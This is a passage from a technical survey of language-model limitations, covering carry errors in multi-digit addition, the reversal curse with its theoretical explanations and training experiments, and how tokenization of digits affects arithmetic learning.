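| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| From the units, stopping at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| From the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
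| From the units, passing through tens that add up to 9 | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| None, but the tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors fall in the two rows where the tens add up to 9, as the hypothesis implied. The last row is especially strong evidence because its sums involve no carrying and a person would find them as easy as those in the first row.

The hypothesis is less accurate about how often the models fail. Random guessing would give 50% in the last two rows, but the models scored between 71% and 86%, so they have at least some information from beyond the next column. Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the heuristic should get 97.4% of hundreds digits right overall, close to the measured scores of 94.6% to 98.0%. That calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, but 9 is the most common. With random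 digits, the heuristic should be right about 95% of the time, and three of the four measured scores are higher.

Adding more numbers makes the lookahead problem worse. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so column sums ending in 7, 8 or 9 leave the next carry uncertain. If the digits are random, that happens in three columns out of ten instead of one. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The units add up to 21, which brings the tens to 30, so the carry is 3 and the sum is 901. With no worked example in the prompt, Mistral got 93% of sums of two numbers completely right, 42% of sums of four and 5.5% of sums of six. The heuristic doesn't explain the whole decline. With eight or more numbers, the models did worse than it predicts, perhaps because they had seen few such sums in training.

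Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in one token, so it produces a three-digit answer in a single step. It got 99% to 100% of the hundreds digits right in all five sets. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016, in which the first token of the answer depends on a carry out of the second half. Accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when the hundreds column added up to 9 and the carry started in the tens, but the model handled sums in which the hundreds column produced the carry by itself.

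The numbers and answers in this test all had six digits, so their three-digit groups were the same whether counted from the left or the right, and misalignment can't explain the errors. In principle, a network that looked ahead by one whole three-digit token would almost never get a carry wrong, because a carry passes through a group only if the two groups being added sum to 999, which happens in one of a thousand random pairs. Llama-3's errors suggest that it looked ahead by one digit and gained little from its larger tokens when an answer needed more than one token.

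Baeumel and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that this is an inherent weakness of current language models, as they call it. Their derivation shows that looking ahead a fixed number of columns isn't enough for every sum. But the prompt contains all the digits before the model starts to answer, so a network can in principle follow a chain of nines through many columns in one pass. The three models they tested had seven or eight billion parameters, and they left open whether larger ones look further ahead. A model that works through the columns from the right in a chain of thought doesn't have to look ahead.

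### What the loss on "A is B" trains

For reversed facts, the derivation starts from the loss, which is the training formula's sum of logarithms with its sign reversed. For a text of two tokens, A and then B, the loss is

L = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

Training on the first term makes A more likely at the start of a text. For the second term, the network receives A, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. One step of training raises the score of B in proportion to 1 − p(B | A), the amount by which the predicted probability fell short of 1. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. All these changes concern what the network predicts when it receives A.

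The reverse question gives the network B and requires A. For text in which A precedes B, the loss has no term for p(A | B), so training does not directly raise the score of A when the input is B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes itself as the first work to attribute the failure partly to the training objective.

The mathematics of probability does connect the two directions. If x₁ and x₂ are the first and second tokens of a text, then

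p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

Someone who knew the full distribution could calculate either conditional probability from the other. A network doesn't do this calculation, and next-token training doesn't test whether its probabilities in the two directions agree. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) extends this point to any order of tokens. The probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token, and the tokens can be taken in any order. A text of D tokens has D! orders, or 120 for five tokens. A model suffers from the factorization curse if it gives the same text a different probability when the tokens are taken in a different order. The reversal curse is the special case in which the order is reversed.

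Kitouni and colleagues argue that training on each text backwards as well as forwards does not fix the failure on reversed facts when names span several tokens. Reversing "Ida Brekke" token by token gives "Brekke Ida", while a question about her still uses the normal order. The training text has to reverse the order of names and descriptions but leave each one intact. Masked training that hides a fixed share of tokens gives the model little practice at producing a whole name if the name is longer than the stretches usually hidden, because part of it almost always stays visible. Kitouni and colleagues instead draw the hidden share at random for each text, anywhere from none of the tokens to all of them.

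They tested these arguments on artificial pairs of keys and values, each made of its own unique tokens. The models had trained on every pair, and the test measured how often they produced the exact value for a key (forward) or the exact key for a value (backward):

| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with each text also reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
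| Masked, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

Kitouni and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 10,000 people, then tested whether the models could produce a person's name from a birth date. Models trained to predict the next token never did, while models trained to fill in masked tokens, with the share masked varying at random, produced 68% of the names. The main comparison used a different architecture for each training objective, but results were consistent when all the objectives were tested on a single architecture, so the objective is a likelier cause than the architecture.

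A remedy that treated every relation as reversible would cause new errors, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. The researchers checked for this with chains of three items, where a model that swapped the two sides of a relation would confuse an item's neighbours. Training with a random share of the text hidden produced no such errors. Next-token training on texts with whole names reversed produced them 44% of the time, until the researchers marked the reversed passages with separators.

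### From the loss to the weights

The loss on "A is B" gives no direct signal for the reverse, "B is A", but training on it can still change the reverse prediction indirectly, because a network uses the same internal values, or weights, for many inputs. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how the network stores what it learns.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, tracked how the weights of two simplified models change during training. The simpler model is close to a square table of numbers Θ, in which Θᵢⱼ is the score of token j after token i. Training on "i, j" raises Θᵢⱼ but does not change Θⱼᵢ, the entry that the reverse question depends on.

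The second model is a transformer with one layer. Zhu and colleagues assumed that each sentence has exactly three tokens (an item, a relation and another item), that each item is a single token, and that the relevant weights start at zero. The training text states some facts in both directions, so the model has examples showing that the two relations are inverses. It states the rest in only one direction. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer in the trained direction approaches 1. In the untrained direction, it never exceeds that of a random guess, 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 800 tokens, this limit is 0.125%.

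Much of this result depends on the assumptions. In both simplified models, each pair of tokens has a nearly separate entry, so one fact is unlikely to affect another. In full-size networks, token pairs share weights much more. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 facts stated in both directions and 60 stated in one. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals. The weights for those reversals stayed close to zero, as the theory implied.

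A similar proof covers chains of facts. A one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences doesn't learn to go directly from A to C. It can reach C by writing B first, which is one reason chain of thought helps.

### Why masked models do better

Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, are much less prone to the reversal curse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that the usual explanation, that these models learn from the text on both sides of a gap, is incomplete.

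If training hides the first word of "Power is Knowledge", the model is given "____ is Knowledge" and learns to put "Power" at the start when "Knowledge" is at the end. The reverse question, "Knowledge is ____", requires "Power" at the end and "Knowledge" at the start. Training on the original sentence doesn't cover that order, so the training objective alone can't explain why the model answers correctly.

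Jeon and colleagues found the missing link in how the weights are arranged. In a one-layer model, the amount that "Knowledge" adds to the score of "Power" is a product:

contribution = α × Y(Power, Knowledge)

Y is the stored association from one word to the other. The factor α measures how much the gap attends to "Knowledge". Most current models use position only to calculate attention, so Y is the same wherever the two words appear. Training on "____ is Knowledge" increases Y(Power, Knowledge) and lowers the corresponding values for wrong answers. The reverse question uses the same stored value.

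To answer the reverse question, the model must also attend enough to "Knowledge". Jeon and colleagues proved that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The correlation was at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens at the three vector sizes they calculated. The proof relies on a statistical assumption about the network's internal vectors that they call an idealization and say real models may not satisfy. Two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, showed patterns consistent with the theory.

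Next-token training on "Power is Knowledge" strengthens the association from "Power" to "Knowledge", but answering the reverse question requires the association from "Knowledge" to "Power". Masked training can strengthen this second association from the same sentence by hiding "Power" and having the model predict it. With either kind of training, the outcome depends on both the loss and which weights the two directions share, so it might be possible to connect the directions without changing the loss.

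### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get a model to reverse learned facts by adding training sentences that carry no new information. Besides "Alice's husband is Bob", the training text contains statements that connect each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model still predicts tokens from left to right, and no training sentence puts Bob before Alice.

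Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer, which stores its associations in a matrix. For a single couple, leaving out the relation words, the matrix has four entries:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | identity | reverse |
| **Output: Bob** | forward | identity |

Many different matrices fit the same training text, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards some more than others. For this model, Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm is low when the rows share a pattern.

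Suppose the training text contains only the forward fact, which requires a 1 in the forward entry. If the reverse entry is r and the identity entries are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + |r|. This is smallest at r = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. Adding the identity sentences requires a 1 in both identity entries. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, at r = 0, but only 2 at r = 1, when all four entries are equal. The reverse entry therefore becomes 1 although no training sentence requires it. Ma and colleagues proved corresponding results for two or more couples. A model trained on forward facts alone gives every possible wife the same score, but adding the identity sentences gives the correct wife the highest score.

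The proof depends on several simplifications. The model pays equal attention to both input tokens throughout, and it represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" from the beginning. The second simplification matters because the input "Bob" now supports the outputs "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the relation has to determine the answer. Training on "husband" favours the husbands' names as answers, so its opposite, "wife", favours the wives' names. Ma and colleagues defend treating the two words as opposites as an idealization of what a model learns in its original training, where relations between words often correspond to directions in the space of internal vectors.

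They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters, on 100 invented couples with real first names. The model answered directly, without a chain of thought. With the plain recipe, which used sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reversed facts. When asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. The proof had broken this tie by assumption.

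The version that worked had three kinds of question and answer:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob"

When the researchers then asked for the wife of Bob, the model named the right woman about 50% of the time, compared with close to zero after training on the forward facts alone. Results were similar for parents and children.

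The success depended on the length of the names and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were numbers of one token each, but fell to 10% with names of three tokens. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory gives a reason for some dependence on weight decay, which also pushes a model towards a small nuclear norm. But a method that needs such careful adjustment on 100 couples is far from a practical solution.

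The working recipe also helps the model more than the phrase "no new information" suggests. In ordinary training on "Alice's husband is Bob", "Alice" appears only as the subject, before the answer. In the second kind of question, the model has to name a wife, and the answer is "Alice". If the model has learned internally that "Alice's husband" means Bob, this question is nearly the same as "Who is Bob's wife?" The model still has to make that connection itself, because "Bob" never appears in the question.

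Even so, a method that works half the time is enough to disprove the claim that next-token training can't teach a model to answer reversed questions. Kitouni and colleagues had called the problem "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective", and Zhu and colleagues had suggested that a model might need to see B before A in training to answer A when given B. Ma and colleagues kept the objective, never showed the model B before A, and still got correct answers. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem that Zhu and colleagues proved, because the theorem's training text contains no identity sentences, and Ma and colleagues also proved that forward facts alone aren't enough. Together, these findings support a narrower claim, that next-token training on a fact stated in one direction doesn't by itself teach the reverse, but other sentences in the training text can supply the missing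 connection, even if none of them states the reversed fact.

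## Training experiments on reversed facts

Researchers can test an explanation of the reversal curse by inventing a fact, training a model on it in one order, and asking for it in the other. They can also keep the facts the same and change the training objective. Except where noted, the models in these experiments answered without a chain of thought or code execution. Most of them are small or several years old.

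### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to make up celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They divided the celebrities into three groups of 30. The training text put the name first for one group, the description first for another, and used both orders, in separate documents, for the third. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

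The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these documents and then asked about each fact with ten prompts that the training text didn't contain. GPT-3-175B, the largest, gave these results:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match. A long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

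Training could make the right name more likely without making it the most likely, and the model would still score zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three at each of four model sizes. In one run of the 175B model, for example, the average was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one.

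Berglund and colleagues are careful about calling the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B" a failure of logic, because a language model learns to predict what people write rather than what follows from it. But people who write "A is B" often also write "B is A", sometimes in the next sentence. A model that had learned this pattern from its training text should have raised the probability of the reversed statement at least a little. People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark.

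Several remedies failed:

- Twenty combinations of training settings for GPT-3-350M, and another twelve for Llama-7B, all left accuracy on reversed questions near zero.
- The third group of celebrities, whose facts appeared in both orders, was there to show the models that such facts are reversible. It didn't help with the other two groups.
- The many wordings of each fact helped only in the trained direction. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024), which imitates the effect of paraphrases inside the network, reports the same limit.
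- With a larger training set of 40,000 documents, GPT-3-350M supplied 99.9% of the names in the trained direction and still got nothing right in reverse.

Another of their experiments replaced descriptions with instructions. Some Llama models learned instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others learned "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training text also contained 1,000 examples of questions followed by their answers. The researchers then asked 100 questions for which the models had seen only the instruction. Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters got more than 80% right if the question came first in the instruction, and less than 7% if the answer came first. The test question was the same in both cases, so its wording can't explain the difference.

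Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences differs from the original training on trillions of words, but Grosse and colleagues studied the original training text, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found the same dependence on order in translation. Text with Mandarin before English had much less influence on translation from English into Mandarin than text with English first.

### Celebrities and their parents

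The best-known example of the reversal curse comes from a test without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

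This test is only suggestive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. To show that learning "A's mother is B" doesn't teach "B's son is A", the researchers would need to know that the text included the first statement and not the second. Some of the 33% may be facts that appeared in the text with the parent first. Some of the failures may involve facts that the model barely learned in either direction.

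Naming a celebrity's child from the parent's name is also harder than the reverse, because many people may share the parent's name, while "Tom Cruise" identifies one famous person. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models that had not been trained to respond to users, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

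The researchers asked GPT-4 for each child ten times and counted a success if any answer was right, so that a correctly named sibling wouldn't count against the model. The notes to their chart give 28% instead of 33%, perhaps as an average over the ten tries. The list contains only pairs for which GPT-4 had already supplied the parent, so its score in that direction is automatically 100% on these pairs.

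### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement about a celebrity, along with three worked examples, and asked for the statement in the other order. Every model scored 100% on both kinds of fact, except the smallest, which scored 97% on one kind. The same kinds of model failed completely at reversing facts they had learned through fine-tuning.

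If the prompt contains the fact, the network can use attention to find the matching description and copy the name beside it. Otherwise, the network receives only the description and has to produce the name from what is stored in its weights.

A test with three worked examples and one relevant sentence is easy. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity facts or put the entire training set into its prompt, then measured which of four names the model assigned the highest probability of matching a description.

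The model answered almost every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning, although a random choice among four names would be right 25% of the time. It did worse than chance because it preferred names that had followed a description somewhere in the training text, whatever the question. The fine-tuned model had learned which names to produce after a description, but not which description each name belonged to.

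Fine-tuning did better when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories from real animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. With fine-tuning alone, the model performed above chance on some reversals. They suggest that other facts can help the model make the reverse connection. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, and can use that fact to connect eagles with birds. Keeping the material in the prompt still worked better.

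They also improved fine-tuning by having a language model restate and reverse the training sentences, then adding its output to the fine-tuning text. On the celebrity facts, this raised the fine-tuned model's score close to the score with all the training text in the prompt. The method uses a model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt to supply the reversed statements that ordinary training text lacks. They tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and left reasoning models for later work.

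### Changing the objective or the text

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Ang Lv and colleagues changed the training objective while keeping the model and the facts the same. They used GLM, a language model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. To fill in a blank, the model restores a removed stretch of text token by token, using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on the celebrity facts with the name first, then tested whether it could supply the name from the description. After training on next-token prediction, it supplied none of the names. After training on filling in blanks, the 2-billion-parameter version supplied 88% of them and the 10-billion-parameter version 74%.

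Llama has no blank-filling mode, so Lv and colleagues added one during fine-tuning. They let each token attend to the text on both sides, hid 15% of the tokens, and trained the model to predict the hidden ones. Half of the training steps used ordinary next-token prediction so that the model could still generate text normally. In the test, each token again attended only to earlier text, and Llama's score on reversed questions rose from 0% to about 70%.

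In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. They trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once reversed. When the reversal keeps names intact, "Ida Brekke is the lighthouse keeper at Norsund" becomes "Norsund at keeper lighthouse the is Ida Brekke", and the model has to predict the name from the description. In another version, they cut each passage into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the segments, but not the words within them.

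The table compares the two approaches on invented celebrities. Both columns of scores are for questions in the untrained direction.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Learned name first, asked for the name | Learned description first, asked for the description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2B and 10B | Next token | 0% | 0% | Lv and colleagues |
| GLM, 2B and 10B | Filling in blanks | 88%, 74% | under 2% | Lv and colleagues |
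| Llama-1, 7B and 13B | Next token | 0% | 0% | Lv and colleagues |
| Llama-1, 7B and 13B | Hidden tokens, attention both ways | 68%, 72% | under 2% | Lv and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7B | Next token | 0% | 4% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7B | Next token, plus reversed text with names intact | 90% | 6% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7B | Next token, plus reversed random segments | 99% | 70% | Golovneva and colleagues |

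Only reversed random segments did well in both columns. Lv and colleagues were puzzled by their own failure with description-first facts and suggested that models expect a name to have many possible descriptions. A simpler reason may be the length of the answer, as with the long names that Kitouni and colleagues discussed. Hiding 15% of the tokens almost never hides a whole description. Reversing the words around an intact name trains the model to produce the description backwards. A random segment can hold an entire description in its normal order, and Golovneva and colleagues found that the method did poorly when they limited segments to less than the length of a typical description.

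Their test on invented biographies of 100,000 people shows how closely a model's abilities follow what it has practised. They asked for a person's name, given six details from the biography:

| Reversed text in training | Full name correct | Last name alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Names intact | 99.0% | 0.3% |

A model trained on text reversed word by word had practised writing the last name straight after the details, and could do only that. A model trained with names intact always wrote the first name before the last, and could hardly ever give the last name by itself. Neither model could find the name from a birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all the other details, so the models had practised predicting it from the whole set. Hiding a random share of the text, as Kitouni and colleagues did, helps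 with this because the model practises predicting the name from many different subsets of the details.

Reversed text also helped when Golovneva and colleagues used it from the start of training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on real text, then asked them to name celebrities given the names of the celebrities' parents. With ten tries per question, the model trained with the best reversal method named 10.4% of the celebrities, compared with 3.9% for a model given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Scores this low are weak evidence about large models, though the gain appeared only in this harder direction.

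The benefits outside these tests were small. Lv and colleagues trained Llama-7B on ordinary maths problems and tested it on reversed ones, which give the answer and ask for a missing number. Their method raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5%, so a model can learn to recall a name from a description without getting much better at reasoning backwards.

### Whether the name comes first

The gap between the two kinds of celebrity facts also appears in multiple-choice tests. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same facts. The models came from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. All six showed the reversal curse on open questions. The researchers then gave the models four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%.

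On multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones, models that had learned the facts with the name first chose correctly 65% to 78% of the time, whether the question asked for the name or the description. Models that had learned them with the description first scored between 22% and 31%, close to guessing, even though they did very well when given the description and asked for the name without answer choices.

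Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began it with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. This helps a model that has learned to go from names to descriptions, because it can recall the description that belongs to each name in the question, but it doesn't help a model that has only learned to go from descriptions to names. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him, although the composer in its training text was Uriah Hawthorne.

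Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as evidence that the models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, and only fail to recall A. But a multiple-choice question includes A in the prompt, so a model can answer it by going from name to description, the direction it was trained on, once for each of the four options. The scores on description-first facts fit this explanation better, because a general understanding of equivalence should work in whichever order the model learned the fact.

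The bias remained when Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the text instead of three, and scores on description-first facts stayed near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with questions about those people.

### Diffusion models and masked fine-tuning

Masked diffusion models, such as the one Shen Nie and colleagues described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), are less susceptible to the reversal curse, which also fits the explanation based on the training objective. However, comparing finished models gives weaker evidence than the GLM test because they also differ in size and training text. Diffusion models can still fail on reversed facts, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a remedy. The paper treats it as an open question whether the curse is only a product of next-token training or a deeper weakness in learning relations.

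Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, brought masking to ordinary left-to-right models without changing how they attend to text. Each training example contains a passage twice, first with some tokens hidden and then complete, and the model trains only on the complete copy. For the invented lighthouse keeper, the example might be:

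____ is the lighthouse keeper at Norsund. Ida Brekke is the lighthouse keeper at Norsund.

The model still predicts each token from those before it. But when it predicts "Ida Brekke", her post is already in the context, so the model learns to go from the post to the name. This masked fine-tuning did better than regular fine-tuning for both models and on both datasets that Pan and colleagues tried.

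### Removing one prediction target

All the successful remedies change several things at once. Training a model to fill in blanks lets it use text on both sides of the blank, gives it varied versions of each fact, and makes it predict the first item from the second. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) separated these effects by removing only the last.

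They call A the source and B the target of a fact learned as "A is B", whichever one a question asks for. They compared next-token prediction, masked training in the style of BERT, and the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues on four sets of invented facts. The simplest set has 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 items and 20 relations that each have an inverse. Every statement is three tokens long. The training text stated 19,800 of the facts in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. The test asked for those 200 in reverse.

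Next-token training still scored near 0% when 99% of the facts were available as examples of how reversal works. Berglund and colleagues had tried the same remedy unsuccessfully with 30 examples, so their attempt didn't fail only because it had too few.

For the main experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the masked training but never hid the source. They continued to hide the relation and the target, and the BERT-style models could still attend to both sides. The last column gives the result:

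| Facts | BERT-style masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

They left out the fourth set, the hierarchy of categories from Lampinen and colleagues, because the change isn't well defined there. The first two columns don't show which method is better in general. For the last two rows, the researchers used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) in one column and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion) in the other.

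In masked fine-tuning, the model still writes the source when it completes the second copy of the passage, but if the first copy shows the source, the model can reproduce it from there. The experiment therefore removes only the need to work out the source from the relation and the target, which is enough to reduce the score to zero. Seeing the source and target together, even with attention in both directions, doesn't teach a model to produce the source from the target.

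Coda-Forno and colleagues also used the three-token facts to test the effect of varying which tokens they sometimes hid. Masked fine-tuning gave some correct reversals whenever it hid the source, and none otherwise. BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it hid both the source and the target, so practice at predicting the source is necessary but not always sufficient.

Another experiment tested only the forward direction. The researchers trained a BERT-style model on forward facts, sometimes hiding the source or the relation but never the target. When asked for the target, the model scored 0%, even though it had used the target to predict the source during training. What a model can produce thus seems to depend on what it has had to predict, in either direction.

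Companies that train a model to answer users often score only the answer, not the question. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that a fact appearing only in the questions might then affect the model's answers without the model being able to state it.

They also checked that successful models hadn't just learned that two names go together. A model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" had to complete "glon are more dangerous than ____". If it had only associated the names, it would have answered "femp", but it never did. Jeon and colleagues count a reversal as valid only if it uses the inverse relation, here "less dangerous than", and treat swapping the names without changing the relation as a possible separate error.

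These results are the best evidence for the explanation based on the training objective. Larger models, more wordings and thousands of reversible examples all left the score near zero. Changing only GLM's objective raised it to 74% or more, and removing a single prediction target from a successful objective returned it to zero. Explanations based on model size, the amount of text or a general inability to handle inverse relations don't predict this pattern.

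Next-token prediction does not by itself prevent a model from learning reversed facts, since Golovneva and colleagues kept it and succeeded by reversing the text. With the usual methods, success depends on whether training makes the model produce the source when given the target. The Identity Bridge of Ma and colleagues is an exception, because it produced some correct reversals without any such training example.

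### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and retrieve it from either item, or it might store the forward and reverse versions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' internal activations just before each model filled in the missing item.

The researchers first measured the distance between the activations for a fact and those for its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. If the model used the same stored fact in both directions, these activations should be closer to each other than to those for other facts. They remained far apart with both kinds of masked training.

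Even if the activations for a fact and its reverse are far apart, a fixed step could still turn any fact into its reverse. To look for this step, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the forward fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. They found no recognisable step for reversal in either model. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. After BERT-style training, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

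Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they stored two entries, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about prediction targets. They acknowledge that the probe can detect only simple, linear patterns. The activations also come from the point where the network is preparing different answers, B in one case and A in the other, so they might differ even if both answers drew on a shared memory earlier in the network. The two analyses also give conflicting results about which kind of training groups facts more strongly by their source.

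If the conclusion is right, masked training fixes the reversal curse only for facts the model has been trained to recall in both directions, and gives it no general ability to reverse what it learns. The model would still recall a fact in only one direction if it learned that fact later through ordinary next-token training. Correcting a fact could also change only one of its two separate entries, so that the model gives the new answer to one question and the old answer to its reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who edited individual facts inside next-token models and found that a change in one direction didn't carry over to the other.

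Whether this matters depends on what "fixed" means. Coda-Forno and colleagues grant that someone interested only in behaviour could say BERT-style models do generalize and treat separate storage as an implementation detail. That view is reasonable for a user who wants the name of the lighthouse keeper. Judged by behaviour, though, masked fine-tuning left Gemma 3 wrong on more than half of the celebrities and on five out of six of the nonsense comparisons.

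## Training experiments that change how letters and digits are split

Researchers can test how tokenization affects a model's handling of letters and digits by training the same network on the same text, split into different tokens. The similar experiments on reversed facts kept the text but changed what the model had to predict. Singh and Strouse thought academic groups couldn't afford to run the tokenization experiments at full scale, and most of the models trained for them are small. These models answered directly, without a chain of thought or code execution.

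In an early experiment in 2021, Rodrigo Nogueira, Zhiying Jiang and Jimmy Lin fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on addition and subtraction with numbers written in several formats. With ordinary subword tokens, the model failed to learn to add five-digit numbers. With a space between the digits, as in "3 2", it still struggled. With a marker for the place of each digit, as in "3 10e1 2" for 32, it learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits. The markers also indicate which column each digit belongs to, so the experiment showed that the written form of a number matters a great deal but did not isolate the effect of splitting it. The model did not learn a rule that worked for numbers of all lengths in any of the formats.

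### What a model reads and what it writes

A tokenizer determines how both the question given to a network and the network's answer are split into tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the two splits separately in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

Their networks are tiny, with about 3.4 million parameters, and learned only sums with answers up to 999. The vocabulary has a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the same network can process 347 as one token or as 3, 4 and 7. Training scored only the answer. The researchers also reversed the digits of every number, so that a model writing one digit at a time starts with the units and doesn't have to work out carries in advance.

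They trained 180 models for each combination, with different settings and random starting points, and tested the five best on 500 new sums. The examples below show the digits in their normal order:

| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Example | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 3\|4\|7 + 2\|3\|1 = 5\|7\|8 | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 3\|4\|7 + 2\|3\|1 = 578 | 98.9% |
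| Whole numbers | Single digits | 347 + 231 = 5\|7\|8 | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 347 + 231 = 578 | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude from how the models learned that the tokens in the answer cause the difference. Models that used single digits throughout learned quickly from every starting point, while those that used whole numbers throughout learned unreliably. Models that mixed the two learned similarly to the unmixed models with the same kind of answer.

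The final accuracies don't support this conclusion. Changing only the question or only the answer lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while changing both lowers it by almost fifteen. The second row of the table is much closer to the first than to the fourth, which it should resemble if only the answer's tokens mattered.

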